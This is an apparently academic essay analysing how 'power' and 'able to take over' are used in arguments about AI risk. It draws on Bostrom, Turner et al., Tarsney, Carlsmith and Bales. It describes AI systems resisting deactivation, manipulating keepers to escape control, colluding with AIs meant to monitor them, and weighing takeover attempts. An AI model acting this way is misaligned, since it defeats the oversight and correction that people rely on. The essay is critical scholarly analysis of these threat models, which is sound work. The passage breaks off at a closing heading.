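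Bostrom's list of six "cognitive superpowers" is the best-known attempt to say which skills matter. *Superintelligence 8* describes how each one would help an AI that wants to take control of the world. Most of these uses also depend on how particular people respond.

| Superpower | Use in a takeover | Whose response matters |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent | whoever controls the computers it runs on |
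| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition | its opponents |
| Social manipulation | escaping control, winning support, steering decisions | its keepers, the public and officials |
| Hacking | stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping control | people who could disconnect or repair the machines |
| Technology research | creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | people who build, supply or face the new technology |
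| Economic productivity | making money to spend on the takeover | customers, and anyone it wants to pay |

Bostrom sets a much higher standard than Carlsmith. According to the guide, he counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of the world's civilization. An AI that met this standard would more plausibly be dangerous than one that merely beat the best human hacker. But even an AI with more skill than all its opponents combined would not necessarily be able to defeat them, because the task could still be too hard for it.

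### All-purpose means

Carlsmith uses the word "power" itself to mean roughly anything that is useful to many kinds of agents, with many different aims, "in a given environment", rather than a set of skills. Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, adopts this definition and gives as examples money and technologies for computing or generating energy. Baldwin would call these fungible resources. The definition does not specify whom these resources would influence, although "in a given environment" is a reminder that money is useful only where somebody accepts it.

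The definition supports an argument about motives. If power helps with almost any goal, then an AI with almost any goal has a reason to seek power, and we can predict this without knowing the AI's goal. Philosophers call this *instrumental convergence*.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, put the idea into mathematics. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and its actions determine the probability of each next state. A reward function assigns a number R(s) to every state s and represents a goal. Rewards count for less the later they come, shrinking by a factor γ (between 0 and 1) at each step. For a given goal, V*(s) is the highest total the agent can expect from s onwards. Turner and colleagues average this over a whole distribution of goals, with two corrections. They subtract the reward for the starting state, which the agent does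 not control, and they rescale the result because the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

A state therefore has high POWER if an agent starting there could do well by many different goals.

Suppose an agent can move from position A to any of three final outcomes and stay there forever, but from position B can reach only a fourth. If it settles on an outcome with reward r, its later rewards add up to γr + γ²r + … = γr/(1 − γ), which the factor in the formula converts back to r. POWER at each position is therefore the average reward of the best outcome the agent can reach from there.

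Suppose that goals are random, so that each outcome gets an independent reward spread evenly between 0 and 1. B's only outcome is worth 0.5 on average. A's agent can take the best of three. The chance that all three rewards are below some number x is x³, and the average of the highest works out at 3/4. (With n outcomes it is n/(n + 1).)

A: 3/4 = 0.75

B: 1/2 = 0.5

Now suppose that nine goals in ten give a reward of 1 to the fourth outcome and nothing to the others, while the remaining tenth are random as before:

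A: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075

B: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Each position leads to the same outcomes as before. The distribution of goals plays the same role here as the weights on trade and arms control do in a ranking of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is "sensitive to choice of distribution", and even a dead end can have the most POWER if the distribution favours it enough.

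They solve this by considering every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. A goal that rewards exactly one of the four outcomes has four versions, one for each outcome. A is the better position for three of them, and B for one. Turner and colleagues prove that if a state's options include a copy of another state's options, it is the better position for at least as many versions as the other state, whatever distribution one starts from. They illustrate a related result with Pac-Man. A player caught by the ghosts can only stay at the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other final situations. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

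The vote counts every version of a goal equally, but people who build AI systems don't choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a goal that doesn't reward bad power-seeking.

The results concern what an agent would have reason to do and do not establish what it could do to people. Turner and colleagues infer that agents of a certain kind would generally stop us from deactivating them, "if physically possible". In their model, people are part of the environment, not separate agents with goals. If an AI could get a law passed by bribing legislators, the model would include a move from the state with the old law to the state with the new one. Including that move assumes that the legislators would take the bribe, so the conversion assumption is made before anything is calculated. In the paper's closing discussion, Turner and colleagues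 acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER tend to disempower others.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general version of the argument. In his framework, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another does, plus some others, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually do nothing and get whatever would have happened after its death.

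Tarsney quotes the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who complains that it is easy to define power so that it is bound to be useful, but that the result is then uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first proofs are elementary, but says they also show that an agent may be willing to take risks or make sacrifices for a more powerful position.

A greater difficulty is that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could predict the choices of agents whose goals we know so little about. His proof uses two positions, which are easy to compare when there are four outcomes. In position C, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In position D, it can give any one outcome a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

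An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome prefers C:

C: 3 × 1/3 = 1

D: 1/2 + 2 × 1/6 = 5/6

An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers D:

C: 1/3

D: 1/2

Tarsney's positions are as hard to rank as Dahl and the New Haven police, even though no other people are involved.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. It is the best position to be in whatever the goal, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting such power would therefore be tempted to try, whatever it wanted, unless it was already doing very well or stood to lose a great deal by trying. The argument predicts much less in a world with many strong actors, where none has a realistic chance of nearly absolute power. It is most informative about an AI that already has a good chance of overwhelming everyone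 else, and it gives no reason to think that any AI will have that chance.

### Overwhelming strength

An AI could be smarter than any human without being smarter than humanity as a whole. Because people increasingly use "superintelligence" for systems that are merely better than humans at some tasks, some writers on AI risk now use *overwhelming superintelligence* for an AI that is smarter than humanity as a whole. When these writers say that an AI would probably kill everyone unless its builders had got its goals almost exactly right, they mean an overwhelming superintelligence or an AI that could quickly turn itself into one.

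Critics of the term have objected that whether an AI overwhelms us depends on the world as well as on the AI's intelligence. If people have taken few precautions, an AI could take over without being far more intelligent than humanity. The same system might succeed if weapons and power stations were connected to the internet, and fail if they were not. One suggested replacement, *takeover-capable AI*, does not mention intelligence.

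Another problem with comparing the AI's intelligence with humanity's total is that people never put all their abilities into a single effort, so the AI would face only the part they managed to coordinate. Likewise, thousands of copies of an AI act as one opponent only as far as they work together. An AI weaker than humanity as a whole could therefore still win, and one stronger than any single government could lose to several that had prepared together.

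Of the four meanings, only overwhelming strength has a definite domain and something like a definite scope. A claim of overwhelming strength still requires what the Sprouts called a policy-contingency framework. It has to include the precautions humanity would be taking, because nobody can judge whether an AI could defeat humanity without some idea of how humanity would be defending itself.

### Sliding from skill to victory

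An argument about AI risk can fail by using "powerful" in two senses. For example, someone might argue that an AI will be powerful because it will be better than us at research and persuasion, and that we could never stop something so powerful. The first "powerful" means good at tasks that bring people power, while the second means able to defeat us. Both claims may be true, but the argument gives no reason to think that an AI that is powerful in the first sense would be powerful in the second.

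Published versions are more careful, but the same shift in meaning can still happen. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, summarizes an argument whose first premise is that some AI systems will be "sufficiently capable to pose an existential risk". Hadshar breaks this premise into smaller claims. The capability claim is that some systems will perform many important tasks "at or above human level". The others are that such systems will arrive fairly soon, pursue goals consistently over long periods, and know that they are AI systems. Many people do important work at human level, pursue the same goals for decades and know what they are, but hardly any of them pose an existential risk. The argument therefore needs a further step from these abilities to the ability to disempower humanity. Hadshar includes disempowerment as a separate premise, but a reader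 who accepts the first premise as worded may think that most of the argument is already established.

A summary of *Superintelligence* can turn its list of skills into control over everything and everyone. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a diagram of the book's central argument, cites the chapter containing the six cognitive skills for a premise called "Superpower". The premise is that a superintelligence would have both the intellect and the physical equipment to take control of "any resources on earth, including humans". Bostrom's high standard for a superpower makes the gap between skills and control smaller than it would be for Carlsmith's advanced capability, but the standard includes neither the physical means nor a reason for humans to submit.

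The slide can also start from all-purpose means, such as money. An AI has a reason to want money because it helps with almost any goal. It doesn't follow that the AI would get any, or that any amount would be enough to defeat humanity. This version of the slide is harder to notice because it involves an old ambiguity in the word "power".

### Power over people and power to bring things about

Political theorists distinguish *power over* others, which Dahl tried to define, from *power to* do things, which someone can have whether or not anyone else is involved. Bales uses the distinction to criticize a simple argument about AI: whenever one party gains power, another loses it; AI systems will gain power; therefore someone, presumably humanity, will lose it.

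The first premise is most plausible if "power" means illegitimate power over others, which Bales calls domination, since domination requires someone to be dominated. The second premise rests on instrumental convergence, which is about power to achieve things. One party can gain that kind of power without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so more able to do what she wants, and her patients also benefit in this way from being cured. Bales concludes that the argument is invalid, though he thinks better arguments could connect AI's gains to human losses, for example if AI systems took resources that people need.

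Even power over others does not always leave them worse off. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for their benefit. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the order in Tarsney's sense. Each also has power over the others in Dahl's sense, because a request for anchovies would change what everyone else agrees to eat. They can all have this power at the same time only because each is willing to defer to the others.

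Power over people also comes in different forms, and someone who has a lot of it may lack the power to do something important. Zhu Di, emperor of China from 1402 to 1424, received gifts and a show of submission from foreign envoys, but often sent them home with gifts worth more than their own. He had authority without much bargaining power. Kevin Systrom, a founder of Instagram, had only 13 employees to give orders to when Facebook bought the company for a billion dollars in 2012, but his fortune let him pay other people to do things. Louis XV of France, who had both authority and wealth, died of smallpox in 1774. That same year Benjamin Jesty, an English dairy farmer with little of either, deliberately infected his wife and children with cowpox to protect them from smallpox, some twenty years before Edward Jenner made the method famous.

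Bargaining power is close to a single quantity because money buys so many things. Jesty's kind of power, which comes from know-how, is specific to each problem, since knowing how to prevent smallpox does not help anyone reverse ageing. Some people expect advanced AI to rely less than humans do on giving orders, and more on trade and know-how. One reason to doubt this is that law, taxation and defence all depend on somebody's ability to command obedience. If AI makes knowledge easy to obtain, lack of knowledge will also less often stop people from getting what they want.

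An AI could bring about a catastrophe with hardly any power over people. Dahl measures A's power over B by how much A's act changes the probability that B does something. If an AI killed everyone without warning, nobody would have done anything it wanted, just as a sentry who shoots an intruder has not got him to obey. If governments gave in to a threat to kill everyone, the AI would have shown enormous power in Dahl's sense, but carrying out the threat might show none. Counting the victims' failure to resist as a response would let us say the AI had power over them, but it would also make murder a form of persuasion.

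An AI could also bypass people without killing, commanding or threatening them. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that whoever plants trees or poisons forests alters the conditions of life for others. Bales adds that an AI would have reason to seek power over humans mainly if it could use their labour or had to fear their interference. A weak AI could not get such power. A sufficiently advanced AI might not need anyone to obey it, so the most dangerous AI might have very little power in Dahl's sense.

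This does not make Dahl's questions irrelevant, but it changes what the answers look like. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* borrows from Max Weber and defines power as an actor's ability "to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". Scope then becomes the outcome, such as a month without electricity or the death of every human being. Domain becomes the people whose resistance the actor would have to overcome. Dahl's arithmetic still works if an outcome o takes the place of B's response:

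M = P(o, given that A does w) − P(o, given that A does not do w)

Suppose an AI attacks a country's electricity grid, and a month-long blackout would be almost impossible without the attack. If the operators carry on as usual, the attack might have a 0.7 chance of causing one. If they disconnect their control systems and run the grid by hand, the chance might be 0.1. The AI and its attack are the same in both cases, but M is about 0.7 in the first and about 0.1 in the second. Anyone who says the AI has the power to black out the country has to state or assume what the operators will do.

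If no person could affect an outcome, the domain would be empty, and only the laws of nature and the AI's equipment would limit what it could do. That is a strong assumption, and it may hold at the end of a plan but not at the beginning. An AI might need nobody's cooperation to release a lethal virus, but it might first have needed somebody to give it access to a laboratory, sell it the materials, or ignore an odd order.

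## "Able to take over" with the actors, targets and issues named

Whether "a superintelligence would be able to take over" is true depends on details the sentence leaves out: who is acting and on whom, what the targets end up doing or losing, what the actor starts with, how long it has, who is trying to stop it, and how likely success must be for the actor to count as "able". Two people could agree on all the relevant facts and still disagree about the sentence because they filled in these details differently.

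### Filling in the sentence

The actor might be one AI system, many copies of it, or a state or company that uses AI. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests counting every copy of a model as a separate AI, because copies have to communicate to coordinate, and their developer may be reading the messages. Copies of one model will probably want similar things, but if each wanted power for itself, their goals would conflict. AIs with different goals might still make a deal, but each could then expect only a share of the power.

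If the actor is a state, people are directing the AI. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American national project that races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. They list keeping a lead in AI and gaining a decisive advantage over other actors from it as separate challenges, which makes explicit the easily missed assumption that a lead can be converted into such an advantage. A state also starts with an army, tax revenue and officials who follow its orders, so its success would not show what an AI could do without them.

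The target could be a company, the public, a government or all of humanity, and what happens to the target also varies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three outcomes. Everyone might die. People might survive but permanently lose the ability to sustain or rebuild a civilization. Or they might survive, perhaps in comfort, but permanently lose influence over civilization's direction.

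Extinction and takeover have different domains, so extinction is not simply a more complete takeover. An AI might need the obedience of only some soldiers, officials and engineers to rule, but to cause extinction it would have to reach everyone, including people in remote places who hardly depend on modern infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill the survivors. A permanent loss of human influence might instead happen gradually, without any disaster.

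Starting resources and opposition are hard to specify because the world will have changed by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. Carlsmith observes that slightly weaker AIs will already exist by then, and the superintelligence's developer may have used them to improve security and monitoring. He still finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities grew extremely fast, but he doesn't think it is obvious. The time available also matters, because an AI that its developer plans to replace in six months must either succeed by then or find a way to survive the replacement.

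"Able" can mean that success is possible in some setting, that it is likely, or that it is nearly certain. Carlsmith warns that saying what an AI "can do" obscures whether an attempt would have a real chance of working or would very likely work. Perhaps you could rob your local drugstore and get away with it, but whether you would try depends partly on how hard it would be. Similarly, a takeover attempt with a 5 per cent chance of success might be a bad bet for the AI, even though that chance would be terrifying for people.

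Here are two ways of completing the sentence:

- In some realistic setting, thousands of cooperating copies of an AI that already ran a country's factories and communications could, over several decades, leave its citizens with no real say in their government.
- A single copy of an AI, starting with an ordinary user's access to the internet, would almost certainly get every government on earth to hand over command of its armed forces within a year, even if they all had AIs nearly as capable to help them resist.

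Someone could accept the claim about the citizens and reject the claim about the armies. For example, the argument that people already delegate many decisions to machines supports the first claim but does little to support the second.

### One system, four targets

Suppose instead that the actor is always a single AI system that is far better than any human in nearly every field and starts with an internet connection and no money. What it needs still depends on whom it is trying to influence and what it is trying to bring about.

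| Statement | Resource | Means | What the target might do | Conversion assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It enters a company's network | skill at finding flaws in software | an intrusion | repair the flaw, disconnect machines, remove the intruder | a usable flaw is within reach and stays open long enough |
| It gets a firm to grant it spending authority | a record of good decisions | an offer to manage the firm's money | refuse, set a limit, withdraw the authority later | good work earns authority, and the authority lasts |
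| It gets a legislature to pass a law | persuasive skill, knowledge of the members | arguments, lobbying, threats | vote no, investigate, repeal the law | changing some minds produces a majority |
| It makes a nuclear-armed state submit without retaliating | new weapons, or access to the state's own systems | an attack or the threat of one | hide its forces, strike first, retaliate, refuse | technical superiority prevents retaliation, and the leaders then give in |

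AI agents have already broken into real companies' networks, so the statement about a network can be true without a superintelligence, at least for some companies. It also depends the least on people's cooperation, because nobody at the company has to do what the AI wants. The staff matter mainly because they might notice and interfere.

"A company's network" could, however, mean any company's network or a particular one's. If the system can get into 95 companies out of every 100, it is almost certain to get into some company. But if its plan depends on one company that keeps its most important machines off the internet, that company may well be among the other five. Getting in also does not guarantee control over what the company does, since an intruder who can read the staff's email cannot necessarily make them ship a product to a new address.

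The spending case does depend on a decision by people. Sienicki and Sienicki separate intelligence from agency, resources, authority and coordination, and point out that recommending an action and carrying it out are different responsibilities. They note that formal authority is a poor guide to actual influence. A system might be technically able to move money without permission, or it might have no access but advise the person who signs. If that person approves every request without reading it, requiring a signature offers little protection.

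A firm might have good reasons to grant the authority, such as rivals saving money by doing the same. This makes the statement easier to believe, but it also means the system has shown less power in Dahl's sense. If the firm was going to hand its purchasing to whichever AI was best that year, the system did little to change the probability that some AI would get the money. The system can also buy only what the firm allows and what suppliers and banks will accept. Permission to buy office furniture doesn't cover buying a laboratory, and the firm may cancel either permission after a single strange order.

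A legislature is harder to analyse because it acts only when enough members agree. Suppose that a law needs 51 votes out of 100, that 45 members firmly support it, and that ten are undecided. The AI needs six of the ten. Suppose also that each would vote yes with probability 0.4 if left alone and 0.6 after hearing from the AI, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least six vote yes is then about 0.17 without the AI and 0.63 with it, so

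M = 0.63 − 0.17 = 0.46

Now suppose that only 42 members firmly support the law, so the AI needs nine of the ten undecided members. The chance is about 0.002 without the AI and 0.046 with it:

M = 0.046 − 0.002 = 0.044

The AI is equally persuasive in both cases, but its power over the legislature is about ten times greater when the vote was already close. We therefore can't work out which laws an AI could get passed just from how well it persuades individuals. Passing a law also doesn't guarantee that it has any effect, since courts may strike it down, officials may ignore it, and the next legislature may repeal it.

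The system could use one success to help with another. Money from the firm could pay for lobbyists, and information from the network could help it choose what to say to each legislator. But one success could also make others harder. If the company discovered the break-in, the firm might cancel the AI's spending authority and the legislature might pass a law against it.

### Making a nuclear-armed state submit

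In most of the detailed arguments about military power, the actor is a state. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, quote both and ask what would have to be true for the first state with a superintelligence to get such an advantage. They argue that anyone who assumes these conditions hold should regard a race to superintelligence as extremely dangerous, but they do not argue that the conditions do hold.

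One of their conditions is that military capability must rise extremely fast or in a sudden jump. Military advantage is relative, so if the improvement is gradual, rivals can build their own systems and roughly keep up. Suppose, unrealistically, that we could measure military capability with a single number. A nine-month lead would make the leader about 1.2 times (2^(1/4)) as capable as its rival if capability doubles every three years, but 512 times (2^9) as capable if it doubles every month.

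Speed also matters because rivals can interfere before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman think that a state can race without a significant risk of war between great powers only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or believe they can win the race themselves. Otherwise, rivals might attack data centres or chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect states to sabotage one another's projects. But states don't always act on such fears. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't do so, and China got the bomb.

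*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that rivals would attack in time. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. The paper adds that either country might still run that risk if it could see the other's AI improving explosively. The conversion assumption therefore includes a guess about what foreign leaders will notice and believe.

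The other condition is that the superintelligence must undermine the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage on this basis. A state with *subnuclear dominance* could subdue its adversaries in many disputes, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a *strategic monopoly* would completely upset the nuclear balance and could do what it liked with its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might bring about such a monopoly by finding submarines and mobile missile launchers, confusing an enemy about what was happening, or building a missile defence that worked.

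Stopping retaliation is difficult because a few surviving weapons may be enough to deter an attack. Katzke and Futerman remark that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not be willing to lose a major city to do so. Suppose a state has four missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all four is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, which leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one survives. If the state instead has a hundred mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37.

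These figures could be too pessimistic about the attacker's chances. A way of seeing through the ocean might reveal every submarine at once, and missile defences could stop some of what survived. But such a method could also fail on all the submarines, for example if the other side had found a countermeasure, and the attacker could not rehearse the whole attack beforehand. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spying to soon erase any lead. Rendall and colleagues reply that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. That comparison is a good reason not to be confident that retaliation would work, but it doesn't show that retaliation would fail.

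An attacker that could prevent retaliation would still have to make the state submit. A disarmed government might refuse to surrender, and the attacker would then have to occupy the country or find officials willing to run it. The government's response also depends on the demand. A government that would give up a disputed island rather than risk a war might launch all its nuclear weapons rather than cease to exist. The claim "It can make a nuclear-armed state submit" is therefore incomplete without a stated demand.

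Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison illustrates a sudden gap well, since the Aztecs had no time to acquire horses, steel swords or guns. It is much less useful for judging nuclear deterrence, because the Aztecs could kill Cortés's men but could not attack Spain, whereas a modern nuclear power could destroy its attacker's cities. Cortés's weapons alone did not decide the war either, since he also had help from smallpox and from many thousands of local people who hated Aztec rule. The comparison also assumes that no other country would have a superintelligence, which is part of what Katzke and Futerman say needs explaining.

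Deterrence might work differently if the actor were an AI pursuing its own aims. A government deters an attack by threatening something the attacker values, but an AI with copies in many countries might have no capital city to lose. Its victims might not know where to aim, and bombing a data centre in another nuclear-armed country could start a second war. An AI that still relied on people for electricity and chips, though, would lose a great deal in a nuclear exchange. Bales suggests that if people had destructive enough weapons that could survive an attack, even purely selfish AIs might leave the Earth to them and take the rest of the galaxy.

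### Does AI gaining power mean humans losing it?

Bales's galaxy example shows that people might lose one kind of power and keep another. Besides domination, or illegitimate power over people, he describes two kinds of human disempowerment. *Incapacitation* means people can no longer build good lives, for example because they can't get food or form relationships. *Disenfranchisement* means humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops. If AIs settled the galaxy and left us the Earth, we would have no say in how most of civilization developed, but we could still live well.

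He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will become much better able to achieve their goals and will not care whether humans flourish. These assumptions alone don't imply that people will lose power, for the reasons already given about power over and power to, so he looks for the extra premises needed.

One argument concerns power over people. Its first premise is that some AI systems will be strong enough to control people while still having something to gain from their labour or fear from their resistance. Bales calls this range of ability the *Goldilocks zone*. If AI improves gradually, it seems likely to pass through such a zone. But the zone may not exist, because any AI able to control people might already have no reason to. Or AI might be in the zone only briefly and might leave people alone again once past it.

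The next premise is that force would serve the AI better than trade. Wars are expensive and risky even for countries that expect to win, and people under attack would use whatever AIs they still controlled to fight back. If several powerful AIs were competing, people might also ally with some against others. An AI that wanted human labour might therefore find it cheaper to pay wages than to use force. Bales doesn't think this would make people safe, because a rich trading partner can also exert pressure, as critics say China does through its Belt and Road lending. But anyone who relies on this possibility has to explain how economic pressure would become disempowerment.

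Bales adds a premise about goals to get from domination to incapacitation or disenfranchisement. An AI that only wants to give good advice on a stock trade within the next minute has little reason to reorganize society. An AI that wants to make as much money as possible, forever, might want to get as much work out of people as it could and might treat even small acts of resistance as threats. Bales says it is an open empirical question whether AIs will have such far-reaching goals. He also mentions that the argument might work without this premise, because many systems with modest goals might together use up what people need, as a swarm of locusts can strip a field although each locust eats little.

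In the other route, AIs might take the land, energy and materials that people need to live, which would not require power over anybody. This could happen even if people were useless to the AIs and no threat to them, so it does not depend on the Goldilocks zone or on force being a better way than trade to get labour. It does depend on the AIs wanting nearly everything and being able to take it.

Bales concludes that the case for human disempowerment is relatively strong if we grant the assumptions of writers such as Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagine far more capable AIs with boundless goals. He thinks the existing arguments for those assumptions are speculative. But he says that the premises he lists don't all have to be true, and some would tend to be true together. An AI capable enough to take most of the world's resources, for instance, would probably also need less from people.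 His list therefore isn't a reason to multiply a lot of small probabilities together.

### How much depends on takeover being easy

The meaning of "able" also affects whether an AI would want to take over. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith tries to set out what he calls the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom and Yudkowsky. His earlier report required only that AIs outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. His reconstruction of the classic argument includes a much stronger premise, that some AIs will be able to take over the world "very easily", with a very high chance of success, and by a very wide variety of methods.

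Carlsmith lists five things that would affect whether an AI that makes plans and cares about their consequences would attempt a takeover. They are how satisfied it would be with the best alternative, how much it would value having taken over, how much it would dislike what it had to do on the way, how likely it was to succeed, and how much it would dislike failing. If the AI weighs these roughly as expected value, we can write them as an inequality. Let B be the value to the AI of its best alternative, F the value of a failed attempt, and p the chance of success. Let T be the value of a successful takeover, after subtracting for whatever the AI disliked doing on the way. It is rational for the AI to try if

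pT + (1 − p)F > B

or, provided that T is greater than F, if

p > (B − F) / (T − F)

If success is certain, an AI has reason to take over if it prefers that even slightly to its best alternative. If success is uncertain, the strength of its preference matters much more. Suppose it values a successful takeover (T) at 100 and a failed one (F) at 0. An AI that values its best alternative at 90 should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, while one that values its alternative at 10 should try at anything above 10 per cent. An AI with little to lose might therefore attempt a takeover that would probably fail.

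Bostrom imagines an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip, and which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of the example shows how little effort or risk Bostrom assumes takeover would involve. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure that its paperclip exists. A successful takeover would make it completely sure, but an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing and getting the paperclip destroyed. Trying would therefore lower its chance of having a paperclip from 99.9 to 99 per cent.

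The variety of methods matters because an AI with more ways to take over would be harder to stop by giving it aversions. Developers might give an AI a strong aversion to lying or killing people, but if it had thousands of ways to take over, it could probably find one that did not trigger the aversion, perhaps by exploiting a difference between its definition of lying and ours. If it could succeed only by deceiving people or breaking into data centres, a few fairly crude aversions might be enough to stop it.

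An AI that could easily take over might still not want to. Carlsmith observes that someone who would accept a flourishing kingdom if handed one might not want a kingdom they first had to destroy with nuclear weapons. The AI might also care about other things that a takeover would disrupt, just as a person might rather spend the month with their family than conquer the world. Defenders of the classic argument can reply that a sufficiently powerful AI could take the kingdom intact without giving up anything else, but they are then assuming even more power than they did at the start.

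One reader objected that the framework misses the main reason for optimism, which is that an AI could get rich and influential lawfully. The reader argued that war does damage and wastes resources, that other AIs would have reasons to resist, and that an AI could sell its services and buy an enormous number of paperclips. Another reader replied that this was only a denial that takeover would be very easy. The objector disagreed, because takeover could be easy and still not be worth it if the AI could get nearly as much by compromising, which in the inequality above means that B is close to T. That is a fair point, but it depends on people and other AIs continuing to offer good terms to an AI that no longer needs them.

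The second reader also pointed out that a lawful and peaceful takeover need not be voluntary. AIs might create an ideology so persuasive that people gave up everything for it, or lobby successfully for the right to pollute the world until people could not live in it. Both would depend heavily on how voters and legislators responded, so the military arguments would be of little use in judging how likely they are.

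Carlsmith thinks the danger remains even if the premise about easy takeover is weakened. In his 2025 essay, he says that his hope of avoiding a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage rests largely on other powerful AIs keeping it in check. People would then depend on those AIs too, and they might join forces with the one they were supposed to be watching, or each might separately stop taking orders. He believes that, by default, we are heading for a situation in which staying in charge would depend on restricting what AIs can do, on AIs not choosing to seek power, or on both.

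Sienicki and Sienicki, writing in October 2026, try to keep the steps of such arguments apart. In one of their illustrative sequences, something an AI does has serious effects, these spread, attempts to intervene fail, a catastrophe on the scale of civilization follows, and the survivors cannot recover. They insist that each transition needs its own evidence. They write the chance of reaching a permanent disaster by way of such a catastrophe as

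P = p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of the catastrophe and Q is the chance that, if it happens, people still avoid extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. If p were 0.2 and Q were 0.9, P would be 0.02. We would then have to add the chance of permanent disempowerment without any catastrophe, which an argument about wars and plagues would miss.

The formula shows where an argument that ends with the catastrophe is incomplete. It does not make a permanent disaster unlikely, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own. Q would also depend on the actor and its aims. The survivors of an accident might be left to rebuild, but an AI that had caused the catastrophe on purpose might keep trying to stop them.

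## Arguments that superior intelligence wins by some route or other

People who expect a superintelligence to win could reply that they don't need to answer all these questions. Someone who has never studied chess openings can still predict that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated player in history, will beat a beginner. If a superintelligence were far better than people at finding ways to get what it wants, it would presumably find one, and we would be unable to say which only because we are worse at finding them.

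### An easy call

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on this reply in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Adler's review, the book distinguishes *hard calls* from *easy calls*. Small changes in the world could upset a hard call, such as a prediction of the steps a superintelligence would take to defeat us. An easy call is a prediction about the final outcome. An ice cube will melt in a cup of water, though nobody can follow its molecules, and the chess program Stockfish will beat you, though you can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is just as easy to predict that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone.

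AISafety.info gives the chess argument in a form that is easy to take apart:

1. You can't reliably predict the moves that a much better player will use to beat you, because if you could, you would be just as good.
2. You can still predict that the better player will win, because they are better at finding winning moves.
3. This kind of prediction works only if there is a large and complex space of strategies, with room for surprisingly effective ones.
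4. The real world is complex enough.
5. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding strategies in it.
6. So a superintelligence could well defeat us, in a way we can't name beforehand.

The third premise is important because no amount of intelligence will beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, a game so small that the child can learn to draw every time. But a large space of options is not enough either. The number of possible twenty-character passwords is enormous, and a genius is no better than a fool at guessing one that a computer picked at random. Intelligence helps when good options are hard to find but there are clues to where they are. A defender of the argument can reply that a genius would trick the password's owner instead of guessing. That is a good reply, but it changes the target from the password to a person, who might not fall for the trick.

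None of the five premises includes the contest's starting position. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it, where steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. Even an agent that is very good at steering can reach an outcome only if some action leads to it. The ice cube example also depends on the starting position, because the ice won't melt if the cup is in a freezer.

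### What chess settles beforehand

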